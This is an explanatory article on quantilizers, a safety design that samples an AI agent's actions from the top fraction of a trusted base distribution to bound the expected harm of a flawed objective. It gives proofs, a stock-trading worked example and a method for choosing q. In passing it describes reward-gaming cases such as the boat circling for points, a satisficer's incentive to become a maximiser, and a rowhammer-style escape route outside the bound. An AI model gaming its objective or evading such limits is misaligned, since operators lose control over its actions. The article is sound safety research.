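# Quantilizers and how operators use them to limit an optimiser's departure from intended behaviour

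## What a quantilizer is and what problem it answers

A quantilizer is a design for an artificial agent that picks its actions partly at random. An ordinary optimising agent looks for the action with the highest score. A quantilizer starts from a probability distribution over actions that its operator considers acceptably safe, such as the actions a person might take in the same position. It then picks at random from the best-scoring part of that distribution, say the top tenth. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the design in 2015 to keep some of the benefit of optimisation while limiting the harm an agent does when its score is wrong.

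### Why a high score can be a bad sign

Taylor gives the example of an agent whose task is to win money on the stock market. According to the abstract of her paper, which MIRI's *New paper* reproduces, such an agent has no regard for whether it causes a market crash. Its score counts only money, so if the most profitable sequence of trades would set off a crash, a maximiser (an agent that always takes the highest-scoring action) will make those trades. This can happen without malice or faulty reasoning, because the operator specified only one of the things they cared about.

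The agent's proxy utility, U, is the score it works from. True utility is what the operator wants, including whatever U leaves out. The hidden cost, c, of an action is the amount by which U overstates its true utility, so true utility equals U − c. When an action's outcome is uncertain, all three are averages over the possible outcomes. The basic theory assumes that c is never negative, so an action can be worse than its score suggests but not better. The theory depends heavily on this assumption about the kind of mistake the operator has made.

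There are many recorded cases of machine learning systems scoring highly on their stated objective while producing a result their designers would consider poor, which is usually called "specification gaming". *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) collects several examples. An agent trained to play the boat-racing game Coastrunners got its best score by circling in one spot and hitting the same boost repeatedly, without finishing the race. Simulated creatures evolved to walk fast grew large legs and fell over, which counted as speed. Others, trained to swim, gained free energy by exploiting errors in the physics simulator.

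Economists know a broader version of the problem as Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who wrote about it in 1975. The popular wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe people using a metric to improve a system until further optimisation has no effect or does harm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal, that is, on how often very large discrepancies occur, so a measure doesn't always fail when it becomes a target. With a long tail, optimising the measure can work against the goal. The stock-market agent plausibly faces a long tail, since almost every trade has a hidden cost near zero and a very few have an enormous one.

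*Embedded Agency* (2019) distinguishes four forms of Goodhart's law, which tend to appear at successively higher levels of optimisation: regressional, causal, extremal and adversarial. Quantilizers are meant to address the extremal form. In *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* (2018), Vanessa Kosoy explains that optimising hard for a proxy is likely to lead outside the region where the proxy is useful. For example, ordinary trades earn money and do no great harm, so among them money is a fair guide to what the operator wants. Causing a market crash lies outside that region, but a maximiser will do it if it scores higher.

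### The procedure

A quantilizer needs a base distribution γ, which gives every available action a probability, and a number q between 0 and 1. The agent uses these and U as follows.

1. Take the actions that γ makes possible, each with its probability.
2. Rank them by U.
3. Keep the top fraction q and discard the rest.
4. Pick one of the remaining actions at random, with the same relative odds as under γ.

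In the third step, the "top 10%" means the best-scoring actions that together hold 10% of the probability in γ, not the best-scoring 10% of all actions. A million bizarre plans that γ almost never produces may take up hardly any of that 10%, however well they score.

Written as a formula, the rule needs a threshold M: the lowest score such that an action drawn from γ has a probability of at most q of scoring above it. A q-quantilizer then picks action a with probability

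- γ(a)/q, if U(a) is above M;
- 0, if U(a) is below M;
- whatever probability remains, if U(a) equals M.

The third case is needed because the cutoff will usually fall partway through some action's probability. When several actions tie at the threshold, the remaining probability must be divided among them. Carey, following Taylor's paper, puts tied actions in an arbitrary order. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) avoids that arbitrary choice by dividing the remainder in proportion to γ. Under either method, no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under γ, and the limit on expected harm depends on this.

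At q = 1, the quantilizer samples from γ unchanged, which makes it an imitator. As q shrinks towards 0, it approaches an agent that always takes the best-scoring action γ could produce. Unlike an unrestricted maximiser, it never takes an action to which γ gives zero probability, however small q is.

### A worked example

Suppose the trading agent can choose from six actions. The figures below are invented and the units are arbitrary. The first two columns of numbers give each action's proxy utility and hidden cost, and the rest give the probability that each kind of agent takes that action.

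| Action | U | c | q = 1 (γ itself) | q = 0.5 | q = 0.1 | Maximiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the money in cash | 0 | 0 | 30% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Buy an index fund | 4 | 0 | 30% | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Buy shares after studying the accounts | 7 | 0 | 25% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Trade with borrowed money | 10 | 2 | 10% | 20% | 50% | 0 |
| Talk up a small company's shares, then sell | 15 | 5 | 4.9% | 9.8% | 49% | 0 |
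| Bet on a fall, then set off a crash | 100 | 500 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1% | 100% |
| *Average proxy utility* | | | 4.79 | 7.97 | 13.35 | 100 |
| *Average hidden cost* | | | 0.95 | 1.89 | 8.45 | 500 |
| *Average true utility* | | | 3.84 | 6.08 | 4.90 | −400 |

With q = 0.1, the agent works down from the highest-scoring action until it has covered 10% of the probability in γ. The crash accounts for 0.1% and talking up shares for 4.9%, which leaves 5%. Trading on borrowed money has a probability of 10% in γ, so it is the threshold action and only half of that probability is included. Dividing the three included amounts by 0.1 gives the agent a 1%, 49% and 50% chance of choosing each action, respectively.

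The maximiser always chooses the crash, because its score of 100 is the highest in the column. The 0.1-quantilizer chooses it 1% of the time. The quantilizer isn't given c, so it can't take the crash's harm into account. It rarely chooses the crash only because people rarely do such a thing, and γ records that. It uses U only to rank actions, so raising the crash's score to a million would leave the probability at 1%.

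True utility is highest here at q = 0.5, even though q = 0.1 sounds stricter. Lowering q raises the proxy utility, but it also concentrates the agent on actions whose proxy scores overstate their true utility. At q = 0.1, the crash alone accounts for 5 of the 8.45 units of average hidden cost.

Quantilizing also does not make a bad base distribution good. If the hidden loss from the crash rises from 500 to 5,000, even the imitator's average true utility falls below zero, to −0.66. Quantilizing then lowers it further, to −2.92 at q = 0.5 and −40.10 at q = 0.1. The operator has to believe that γ is tolerable on average before sampling from its top end makes sense, but much of the appeal is that they need not believe every action in it is tolerable. *Embedded Agency* compares γ to a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. A random pick is very likely safe, but someone who selects as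 hard as possible may end up with the rotten one.

Quantilizing can sacrifice performance. If every hidden cost in the table were zero, the 0.1-quantilizer would be giving up a true utility of 100 for one of 13.35. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) makes this objection to all methods that have an agent optimise "less strongly". It predicts a significant loss of performance because the limit applies to all of the agent's planning, not just the harmful part, and concludes that such methods probably won't be cost-effective as a safety measure. The objection is serious when U is nearly right but much weaker when the top scores are mostly error, as in the example. An operator often won't know beforehand which case they are in.

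### Why not just accept "good enough"?

Satisficing is an older and simpler way to keep an agent from optimising too hard. Herbert Simon introduced the term in 1956 to describe how a decision-maker searches until they find an option above some acceptable level and then stops. A satisficing trading agent might accept any option with a proxy utility of at least 7.

Four of the six actions in the table pass that test, including the crash. The rule doesn't set the probability of choosing each of the four, so the agent's choice depends on how it happens to search. Arbital's *Mild optimization* gives the example of an agent that must paint one car pink with a probability of at least 0.95. A modest plan passes, but so does one that goes to extraordinary lengths to reach 0.99999999.

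One of those extreme options is for the agent to replace itself. Stuart Armstrong argued in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) that a maximiser for U can expect to achieve at least as much U as a satisficer in the same position. Becoming a maximiser therefore meets the satisficer's target whenever remaining a satisficer would, and sometimes when it would not. A reader of the post gave an example in which a satisficer wants an expected nine paperclips and enters a game that starts with a coin toss. If it loses the toss, it gets eight paperclips. If it wins, the host offers nine, then ten if it refuses the nine. A satisficer would accept the nine because that meets its target, so its expectation before the toss is only 8.5. A maximiser would hold out for ten, which gives an expectation of nine. The satisficer can therefore meet its target only by becoming a maximiser before the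 coin lands.

Other readers replied that Armstrong had set the problem up badly and that the limit belongs inside the utility function. If utility stopped rising at nine paperclips, they argued, the agent would have no reason to become something else. Armstrong answered that this describes a maximiser with a bounded utility function. That seems right, and the change also adds little safety. Arbital gives the example of an agent whose utility is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. It gains nothing from more pink cars, but it still prefers a 0.9999 chance of success to a 0.999 chance, and it will use whatever resources it can find to get the higher chance.

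MIRI presents quantilizing as a formal version of satisficing that can avoid this trap. Building a maximiser may be a good way to clear a threshold, but it is not in general a good way to draw a random action from the top tenth of γ. If people in the agent's position hardly ever hand their decisions to a powerful optimiser, that step has a tiny probability under γ, and the quantilizer can multiply that probability by at most 1/q. This protection comes from γ rather than from any aversion in the agent, so a quantilizer will also delegate to a powerful optimiser where people ordinarily do so.

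### Origin

The earliest post listed on LessWrong's *Quantilization* page is Taylor's, from 28 September 2015. MIRI announced her full paper, *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization*, that November. She had written it for a workshop on AI, ethics and society at the 2016 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. The bibliography site RankDBLP lists the workshop as taking place in Phoenix, Arizona, on 13 February 2016. In January 2016, Taylor published a second post that recast the design as an answer to Goodhart's law. In this interpretation, the agent treats U as an estimate that is accurate on average over γ, and assumes the worst about where the errors lie.

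More people have praised quantilization than used it. In his forum post *When to use quantilization* (2019), Carey called it one of the best innovations in AI safety up to then and said the field had paid it little attention. LessWrong describes it as more of a theoretical tool than a design somebody could build.

### What the operator supplies

Adam Jermyn's *Quantilizers and Generative Models* (2022) reduces Taylor's definition to three ingredients, all supplied by the operator: a base distribution (γ), a quantile (q) and an ordering over outputs (U). The operator writes U knowing that it is incomplete, and needs it only to rank actions sensibly. γ describes the behaviour the operator is prepared to trust on average. The number q sets how far the agent may move from γ in pursuit of U.

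## How q limits the expected harm

Whatever the hidden cost c is, a q-quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times that of an agent that samples from γ unchanged. In MIRI's examples, this limit is ten times the expected cost under γ at q = 0.1 and a hundred times at q = 0.01. The proof is short and relies only on the sampling rule and the assumption that c is never negative.

### The proof

The density ratio of an action a is P(a)/γ(a), its probability under the agent divided by its probability under γ. The first step is to show that no action has a density ratio above 1/q. The sampling rule gives actions above the threshold score a density ratio of exactly 1/q, and actions below it a ratio of 0.

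Only the threshold action needs a proof, which Carey gives. The agent gives this action, a, probability 1 − A/q, where A is the total probability in γ of all higher-scoring actions. Together, a and the higher-scoring actions have total probability at least q in γ, because otherwise the cutoff would be further down the ranking. So γ(a) + A ≥ q. Dividing by q and rearranging gives 1 − A/q ≤ γ(a)/q, so the agent gives a at most 1/q times its probability in γ. If several actions tie at the threshold, dividing the remaining probability among them in proportion to γ gives them all the same density ratio, which is at most 1/q by the same argument.

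The second step brings in the cost. Since P(a) ≤ γ(a)/q for every action, and c(a) is never negative, multiplying both sides by c(a) preserves the inequality. Adding up over all the actions gives

Σ P(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ γ(a)c(a) ≤ k/q.

The left-hand side is the agent's expected hidden cost. The base cost, k, is the operator's upper limit on the average hidden cost of actions drawn from γ. The proof requires nonnegative costs because a negative c(a) would reverse the inequality for that action.

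In the trading example, the average hidden cost under γ is 0.945, so the limit is 1.89 at q = 0.5 and 9.45 at q = 0.1. The actual costs are 1.89 and 8.45. The agent reaches the limit at q = 0.5 because every action with a hidden cost lies wholly inside the top half of γ. At q = 0.1, the cutoff excludes half the probability of trading with borrowed money, along with the cost attached to that half. In general, the agent's expected cost is the average cost under γ, minus the discarded part's contribution to that average, all divided by q, so it equals the limit when the discarded part contributes nothing.

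### The chance of a catastrophe

The proof holds whatever c measures, so an operator worried about a particular disaster can let c(a) be the probability that action a causes it. The average of c is then the overall probability of the disaster. If an action drawn from γ causes the disaster with probability p, an action chosen by the quantilizer causes it with probability at most p/q.

If p is 0.001, the limit is 1% at q = 0.1 and 10% at q = 0.01. At q = 0.001 it is 100%, which is no limit. The trading agent reaches this limit. The crash makes up exactly the top 0.1% of γ, so a quantilizer with q = 0.001 causes it every time, as the maximiser does. The bound therefore helps the operator little unless q is well above p.

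### What the operator has to know

The bound holds even if the operator doesn't know what the harm is. MIRI gives the example of an AI system whose task is to cure cancer. One way to reduce cancer rates is to increase the rate of some other terminal illness, and a badly specified score might rank that plan very highly. An operator relying on a list of forbidden plans would have to think of this one first. With a quantilizer, the operator only needs γ to almost never produce such a plan. The same quantilizer meets the bound for every non-negative cost at once, because the density ratios don't depend on the cost.

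The bound also allows different definitions of harm. In her 2015 post, Taylor suggests measuring cost by how much worse an action leaves the operator than doing nothing would, with a cost of zero if the action leaves them better off. The proof works for that cost without change.

The operator needs a rough idea of how much harm actions drawn from γ cause on average. Without one, the bound only limits expected harm to a multiple of an unknown amount.

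The bound also applies to the average cost, which can differ greatly from the cost of any single action. The 0.1-quantilizer in the trading example has an expected hidden cost of 8.45, but each action it might take costs 2, 5 or 500. An operator who could not survive a single loss of 500 needs to know how likely that loss is, and Markov's inequality gives an upper limit. For a non-negative quantity, the chance of reaching t is at most the average divided by t, so the chance of a hidden cost of at least t is at most k/(qt). If k is 0.945 and q is 0.1, the chance of losing 500 or more is at most 1.89%, compared with a true chance of 1%.

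### Why quantilizing is the best use of the allowance

Other designs could also keep an agent close to γ, and one of them might offer the same protection with a higher score. Taylor addresses this in the post by starting from the protection and deriving the agent from it. The agent's expected cost must be at most 1/q times the average cost under γ, for every non-negative cost function. Taylor calls this the conservative cost constraint.

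Any agent that meets the constraint must keep every density ratio at or below 1/q. Suppose an agent takes some action a* with probability P(a*) greater than γ(a*)/q, and let a cost function equal 1/γ(a*) for that action and 0 for all others. The average cost is γ(a*) × 1/γ(a*) = 1 under γ, but P(a*)/γ(a*) under the agent, which is more than 1/q, so the agent breaks the constraint. If γ(a*) is zero, this cost function is undefined, but any positive cost on a* alone averages zero under γ and more than zero under the agent, which also breaks the constraint.

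The constraint on costs and the cap on density ratios are therefore the same condition. The remaining problem is to maximise average proxy utility when no action may receive a probability above γ(a)/q. A quantilizer solves this by giving the highest-scoring action as much probability as its cap allows, then doing the same for the next highest, until the probabilities add up to 1. Any other distribution leaves some action below its cap while a lower-scoring action has some probability, so moving probability from the lower to the higher would raise the average.

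In the trading example at q = 0.1, the quantilizer assigns the crash and talking up shares the most probability their caps allow and assigns the rest to borrowed money, which gives an average proxy utility of 13.35.

A cruder design is an agent that usually imitates people and occasionally maximises. To keep the crash no more than ten times as likely as under γ, such an agent can maximise only about 0.9% of the time. Its limit on expected harm is then the same as the quantilizer's, but its average proxy utility is 5.64, less than half the quantilizer's. This is because it raises the probability of only one action to the tenfold limit and leaves every other action with a density ratio slightly below 1.

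Requiring the limit to hold for every possible cost function is strict, and a commenter on Taylor's post doubted that it was practical. In general, there seems to be no efficient algorithm that meets this requirement when q is too small for the agent to find good actions by drawing samples. Training is also difficult because the true cost is unknown and can't be given to the agent. The commenter suggested applying the requirement only to cost functions that a machine learning model could represent and learn. One model would search for a cost function on which the agent compares badly with γ, while the agent trained to do better on whatever that model found. Under this weaker requirement, the converse no longer holds. Its proof needs a cost function concentrated on a single action, and if the model can't represent such a function, the agent may exceed the cap on that action undetected.

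The discussion under the post also described a betting game that tests the density ratio directly, without anyone having to write down a cost function. A coin toss decides whether the agent or γ supplies an action, and a second system may bet that it came from the agent, staking ten to win one. The bet is profitable on average only for actions with a density ratio above ten. If the second system can find no profitable bets, then as far as it can detect, the agent is within the cap for q = 0.1.

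### An adversary who chooses the cost

The same result can be read more pessimistically, with an adversary choosing the hidden cost after seeing how the agent behaves. The adversary must respect the operator's one assumption, that the average cost under γ is at most k. Putting a cost of x on action a adds γ(a) × x to that average, so the adversary can assign large costs to rare actions without exceeding k.

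The adversary does best by putting the whole cost on the action with the highest density ratio. An action with probability γ(a) can carry a cost of k/γ(a), which makes the agent's expected cost k × P(a)/γ(a). Suppose k is 1 in the trading example. Against the 0.1-quantilizer, the adversary can put a cost of 1,000 on the crash, which the agent chooses 1% of the time, for an expected cost of 10. Putting about 20.4 on talking up shares, which the agent chooses 49% of the time, also gives 10. Putting the whole cost on borrowed money gives only 5. Against an imitator, every placement gives 1 because every density ratio is 1.

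An agent's guaranteed value is the lowest expected true utility that is consistent with the operator's assumption about the hidden cost. The adversary's move gives a formula for it:

guaranteed value = average proxy utility − k × highest density ratio.

For the maximiser in the example, the guaranteed value is 100 − 1,000, or −900. The formula also shows why a quantilizer randomises. Always buying shares after studying the accounts gives a density ratio of 4, because people do that 25% of the time. With k at 1, this moderate-looking policy has a guaranteed value of 7 − 4 = 3. A quantilizer with q = 0.25 has the same highest density ratio but an average proxy utility of 10.14, so its guaranteed value is 6.14. Instead of committing to one action, on which the adversary could concentrate all the harm, the quantilizer spreads its probability and can take higher-scoring actions without raising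 the highest density ratio.

If the agent ever takes an action that γ gives zero probability, the adversary can make that action arbitrarily harmful without raising the expected harm under γ. Carey, who sets out Taylor's results with full proofs, shows that such an agent's expected true utility has no lower limit.

Some designs combine imitation with optimisation by adding the two objectives together, so the agent chooses the single action with the highest weighted sum of proxy utility and resemblance to the demonstrations. When actions vary continuously, as the force on a robot's joint does, any single action has probability zero under a smooth γ, and Carey concludes that the possible loss is unlimited. Weighting imitation more heavily doesn't change this. The conclusion assumes that the adversary can target one exact action, but a real hidden cost would probably affect neighbouring actions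 similarly. An operator who assumes this can get better guarantees than the theorem gives, but quantilizing was meant to avoid such assumptions about the harm.

### If the operator knew the cost

If an operator knows only that c is never negative and averages at most k, k/q is the best limit available. If they instead know the cost of every action but not how U will rank them, the worst case is that U ranks the most costly actions highest. The quantilizer's expected cost is then the mean cost of the most costly fraction q of γ.

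Financial risk managers call this quantity conditional value at risk (CVaR) or expected shortfall. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) defines it as the expected loss in the tail of probability α, where α corresponds to q. For example, a trader might report the average loss in the worst 5% of outcomes.

CVaR can also be defined using the density ratio. According to *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2021), it is the expectation under the worst distortion of the original distribution that raises no outcome's probability density by more than a factor of 1/α. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) gives the formula for a finite list of outcomes, using 1 − α for the size of the tail. A quantilizer is subject to the same cap on the density ratio. A risk manager shifts probability towards the largest losses to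 see how bad things could get, whereas a quantilizer shifts it towards the highest proxy scores, which is harmful to the extent that these coincide with the largest losses.

In the trading example, the three actions with hidden costs are also the three with the highest scores, in the same order. At q = 0.1, the CVaR of the hidden cost is therefore 8.45, the same as the quantilizer's expected hidden cost. An operator who knew only the average hidden cost would have had to allow for 9.45.

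A formula that *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* takes from Rockafellar and Uryasev's work of 2000 connects these two figures. In the notation used here, CVaR is the smallest value that the following expression can take as t varies:

t + (1/q) × the average under γ of max(c − t, 0).

CVaR is the smallest value over all t, so any t gives an upper limit. Setting t to 0 gives the original bound, the average of c divided by q. In the trading example, setting t to 2 gives 2 + 10 × (0.049 × 3 + 0.001 × 498) = 8.45.

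How much the extra knowledge helps depends on how the harm is spread across γ's actions. If every trade carries a hidden fee of 1, the original bound allows for an expected fee of 10 at q = 0.1, but no ranking could make the agent pay more than 1, as setting t to 1 shows. For a rare disaster that γ causes with probability p, and only through actions that are certain to cause it, the CVaR is p/q for any q above p. Knowing which actions are disastrous wouldn't lower this worst case if the operator had no say in how U ranked them. The original bound is therefore very loose for ordinary harms that most actions share, but about right for the rare and enormous ones that motivated the design.

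### Counting selection in bits

Selecting the better half of γ takes one bit of information, the answer to one yes-or-no question. Selecting the top quarter takes two bits, and selecting the top fraction q takes log2(1/q) bits, which is about 3.3 bits at q = 0.1 and 6.6 at q = 0.01. Each additional bit doubles the limit on expected harm.

In 2021, the LessWrong user itaibn0 used this way of counting to argue that quantilizers fail as a safety measure. The user claims that a quantilizer with q = 2⁻ⁿ does about as well at any goal as a perfect optimiser limited to strategies specified in n bits. The claimed match holds to within a fixed number of extra bits, and the argument needs it to hold in both directions.

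The short-output optimiser can match the quantilizer by choosing from a long numbered list of strategies that a pseudo-random number generator samples from the space of all strategies. About one in 2ⁿ of the listed strategies belongs to the top 2⁻ⁿ of that space. The optimiser only needs to output the number of one such strategy, along with a fixed instruction to run the generator and carry out that entry. With q = 0.01, for instance, a list of 500 entries has a better than 99% chance of containing a strategy from the top 1%, and nine bits are enough to number the entries.

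If a strategy drawn at random from the base distribution carries out any given n-bit plan with a probability of roughly 2⁻ⁿ, then a quantilizer with q slightly smaller than this must choose the best n-bit plan or something that scores at least as well. This assumes a setting where short descriptions can produce elaborate behaviour. One of itaibn0's examples is walking to a computer and typing in a program.

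From this equivalence, itaibn0 concluded that quantilizing amounts to restricting an AI's output. MIRI's researchers had already considered controlling AI by restricting its inputs and outputs. By itaibn0's account, they had mostly found that approach unsatisfactory, so itaibn0 argued that quantilizing should fare no better.

The replies focused on the choice of γ. One commenter described a humanoid robot whose job is to make coffee. If γ consists of random motor commands, almost all of them leave the robot twitching on the floor, and q would have to be extremely small before the robot did anything useful. If people instead operate the robot with a joystick, succeed about half the time, and provide the data for a model that imitates them, a quantilizer that samples from the top 25% of the model's behaviour will do better than the people did. The commenter accepted that this is technically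 equivalent to combining an imitator of humans with a superintelligence that can output only two bits, which serve as the random seed for the imitated human. Another commenter agreed that a quantilizer is safe or capable only relative to its base distribution, and asked whether itaibn0 was assuming a uniform one. The answer was that the argument assumes only that random strategies carry out an n-bit plan about one time in 2ⁿ.

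That condition is plausible for random keystrokes, but there is no particular reason to expect it to hold for human behaviour. Suppose a dangerous program is short enough for random typing to produce it fairly often, but people in the agent's position would type it only once in a billion times. At q = 0.01, a quantilizer based on those people types it at most once in ten million times, however short the program is. The objection is right about quantilizing over random noise, where any q small enough to be useful makes the bound too loose to be informative. If the operator has reason to trust γ, the objection shows only that a quantilizer adds a few bits of selection to behaviour that was already tolerable.

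In that setting, a short output is an effective safeguard. Suppose a random process outside the optimiser's control draws N actions from γ, and the optimiser may only pick one of them. It can pick an action a only if a is on the list, which has probability at most N × γ(a). The density ratio is therefore at most N, regardless of the optimiser's capability or goal. Ordinary output restrictions are unsatisfactory because a few bits can mean anything to whoever acts on them, but here the bits can only select among actions that γ produced.

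The coffee-robot commenter noted that two systems can give the same probabilities over actions but work quite differently inside, and that one may be more likely than the other to use something like rowhammer, an attack in which software alters a computer's memory by repeatedly accessing nearby memory cells. The proof covers only the actions that γ ranges over, so the bound excludes any effect that a powerful optimiser inside the agent might have on the world through its own hardware while it is still computing.

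Counting in bits also helps show how much the operator can ask for. A task that needs 30 bits of selection beyond what people ordinarily do would require a q of about one in a billion, and the limit on expected harm would then be about a billion times the expected harm under the base distribution.

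## How an operator turns trust into a value of q

The limit on expected harm is k/q, so an operator needs a figure for k to choose q sensibly. High trust means a small k, which permits a small q. The operator has to judge γ and U together, because hidden cost is only the harm that U leaves out. k can therefore be small for a careless base distribution if U already includes the damage that carelessness does, and large for a careful one if U omits the harm from a mistake that people in the agent's position often make.

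### A ceiling on cost, or a guarantee to maximise

The simpler way to get from k to q is to name the largest expected hidden cost the operator would tolerate. Setting k/q equal to that ceiling gives

q = k / ceiling.

In the trading example k is 0.945, so an operator who will tolerate an expected hidden cost of 2 sets q at about 0.47. The same formula works for the probability of a disaster. If γ causes the disaster once in 10,000 actions and the operator will accept a 1% risk, q is 0.01. When k is higher than the ceiling, the formula gives a q above 1, and neither a quantilizer nor an imitator can be guaranteed to stay under the ceiling.

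In *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, Gillen (2023) objects that the operator knows neither the cost function nor how much cost is too much. The second objection is weaker when c is the probability of one particular disaster, since engineers routinely set such limits. It is fair for a general cost, because the ceiling doesn't depend on how much the agent gains by reaching it. For example, a ceiling of 2 gives the same q whether the best trades score 15 or 15,000.

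An operator who measures k in the same units as U can do without a ceiling and choose the q with the highest guaranteed value. For a q-quantilizer, the guaranteed value is

E[U] − k/q,

where E[U] is the quantilizer's average proxy utility. Lowering q raises both terms, and the best q is the point beyond which the second rises faster than the first.

Taylor's January 2016 post uses this version, where k limits U's average error over γ in either direction. In the worst case every error is an overestimate, so the hidden cost is again non-negative. Taylor also lets the agent do nothing, an option she values at zero. The agent acts only if the best quantilizer has a positive guaranteed value. Randomising between acting and doing nothing never helps, because it only multiplies the guarantee by the probability of acting.

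Kosoy's 2018 version replaces k with η, the average amount by which U overestimates the true utility under γ, counting underestimates as zero. If half of γ's actions score 10 too high and the other half 10 too low, the plain average error is zero, which hides the overestimates. Taylor's k is 10, and η is 5. Kosoy's figure gives the better guarantee here, because underestimates can't hurt an operator who wants a lower limit on true utility.

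Kosoy treats the choice as a zero-sum game against the adversary described earlier, who here picks a cost that averages at most 1 under γ. The agent receives U minus η times that cost. She shows that the ceiling and the guarantee are nearly the same method, because a strategy that is best for some η is also best under some ceiling. An operator who works with ceilings instead gives up only a reason for choosing one ceiling over another.

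### Deriving the best q

The best q follows from the guarantee by a short derivation. Let M be the threshold score, as before. Let S be the total proxy utility in the top fraction q of γ, which means each action's score times its probability under γ, added up over that fraction. The quantilizer's average proxy utility is S/q, so

guaranteed value = (S − k)/q.

This has the form of an average, a total of S − k shared over q. Widening q slightly brings in actions that score M, and a new entry raises an average only if it is above it. The operator should therefore widen q for as long as M is above the guaranteed value and stop when the two are equal. At that point M = (S − k)/q, which rearranges to S − qM = k. The left-hand side is the amount by which the included scores exceed M, weighted by probability, so the rule is

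E_γ[max(U − M, 0)] = k,

where E_γ means the average under γ. The operator solves this for M, and q is the share of γ that scores above M. Since M is also the guaranteed value, a quantilizer with the best q samples from exactly those actions whose scores are higher than what it can guarantee.

With k at 0.945, the trading example gives M = 6.6. Four actions score above that, by 0.4, 3.4, 8.4 and 93.4. Multiplying these excesses by the actions' probabilities and adding them gives 0.100 + 0.340 + 0.412 + 0.093 = 0.945, which equals k, as the rule requires. The four actions together have 40% of the probability under γ, so q is 0.4. The guaranteed value is 6.6, compared with 6.08 at q = 0.5 and 3.90 at q = 0.1. No action scores between 4 and 7, so any k between about 0.79 and 1.98 would have given the same q, which shows that the operator sometimes needs only a rough value of k.

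No other way of choosing among γ's actions has a better guarantee. Suppose each action's hidden cost is the amount by which its score exceeds 6.6, or zero if it scores less. This cost averages 0.945 under γ, so it is consistent with the operator's assumption, and it leaves no action with a true utility above 6.6. Choosing this cost is the adversary's best strategy in Kosoy's game.

The rule also covers the extreme cases that Carey discusses in his 2019 post. If every action has the same score, departing from γ gains nothing and the agent should imitate γ. If k is zero, the agent can take the best action γ ever produces. Between these extremes, quantilizing does best when γ fairly often produces actions that score well above the average.

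### How the spread of scores changes q

The best q for a given k depends on how γ's actions score. Suppose first that scores are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The average excess over M is then (1 − M)²/2. Setting this equal to k gives q = √(2k) and a guaranteed value of 1 − √(2k), for k up to 0.5. At k = 0.02, the best q is 0.2 and the guaranteed value is 0.8. The imitator, with an average score of 0.5, guarantees only 0.48.

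Now suppose scores follow an exponential distribution with an average of 1, so most are low but a few are very high. The share of γ above M and the average excess over M are both e^(−M). The rule then gives q = k, with a guaranteed value of ln(1/k).

| k | Uniform scores: best q | Guaranteed value | Exponential scores: best q | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.1 | 2.30 |
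| 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| 0.005 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.005 | 5.30 |

With uniform scores, the operator must cut k to a quarter to justify halving q, because the best action scores only 1 and harder selection gains little. With exponential scores, halving k halves q. The operator uses all of the extra trust to select harder, so the limit on expected hidden cost, k/q, stays at 1.

An operator could also misread a long upper tail. The calculation treats the high scores as real except for an average error of k. If the tail consists largely of glitches, k is large, and an operator who sees the high scores but doesn't raise their estimate of k will set q much too low.

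### The price of misplaced trust

Suppose scores are uniform and an operator believes that k is 0.005. The operator sets q at 0.1 and expects a guaranteed value of 0.9. If k is really 0.1, the average score is still 0.95, but the limit on expected hidden cost is 0.1/0.1 = 1, so the guaranteed value is −0.05. The right q, 0.45, would have guaranteed 0.55.

Trusting too little lowers the guarantee by less than trusting too much. An operator who believes that k is 0.1 when it is 0.005 sets q at 0.45 and gets a guarantee of 0.77 instead of 0.90, a loss of 0.13 compared with 0.60 for the opposite mistake.

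The gap is wider with exponential scores. An operator who believes k is 0.005 when it is actually 0.1 gets a guarantee of −13.7 instead of a possible 2.30, while the reverse mistake lowers the guarantee from 5.30 to 3.25. In the trading example, an operator who estimates k at 0.05 gets q = 0.001 and a supposed guarantee of 50. The agent then sets off the crash every time, and the true utility is −400.

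An operator who isn't sure of k can use the highest plausible value, and the guarantee then holds for every smaller k as well. A less strict operator might assign probabilities to different values and use the average, because the guarantee falls in proportion to k. Unlikely but bad values dominate that average. For example, if there is a 90% chance that k is 0.005 and a 10% chance that it is 0.1, the average is 0.0145. With uniform scores, using this average instead of 0.005 raises the best q from 0.1 to 0.17.

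### Estimating k from reviewed samples

The most direct evidence about k comes from having people review actions drawn from γ. Suppose reviewers examine n independent samples and find no catastrophe. If the true probability of a catastrophe is p, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls below 5% once p exceeds about 3/n. So 3/n is an upper limit on p with 95% confidence, which statisticians call the rule of three.

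The quantilizer's risk is at most p/q. To keep it to 1%, the operator needs p to be at most q/100, and showing this takes about 300/q samples with no catastrophe. That is 3,000 samples at q = 0.1 and 300,000 at q = 0.001. Keeping the risk to one in a million at q = 0.1 would take 30 million. A single catastrophe in the sample raises the upper limit on p to about 4.7/n, so the operator would need over 50% more samples to support the same claim.

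An average cost is harder to estimate when rare events make up much of it. In the trading example, the crash accounts for 0.5 of the 0.945 but happens once in a thousand trades, so a review of 500 trades has a 61% chance of containing no crash. The remaining costs average 0.445. An operator who took that for k would set q at 0.15 and expect a guarantee of 9.27, but the agent's average true utility would be 5.93. If a crash cost 5,000 instead of 500, a review with no crash would look the same, but the average true utility would be about −24.

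A more careful operator would treat the crash separately. A clean review of 500 trades limits its probability to 0.6%. If no trade can lose more than 500, crashes add at most 3 to the average cost, so k could be as high as 3.445. The best q is then 0.7 and the guaranteed value is 1.91. This operator gives up much of the performance for lack of data, but the data support the guarantee. If losses could reach 5,000, the same 500 trades would not support any positive guarantee, and by Taylor's rule the agent should do nothing.

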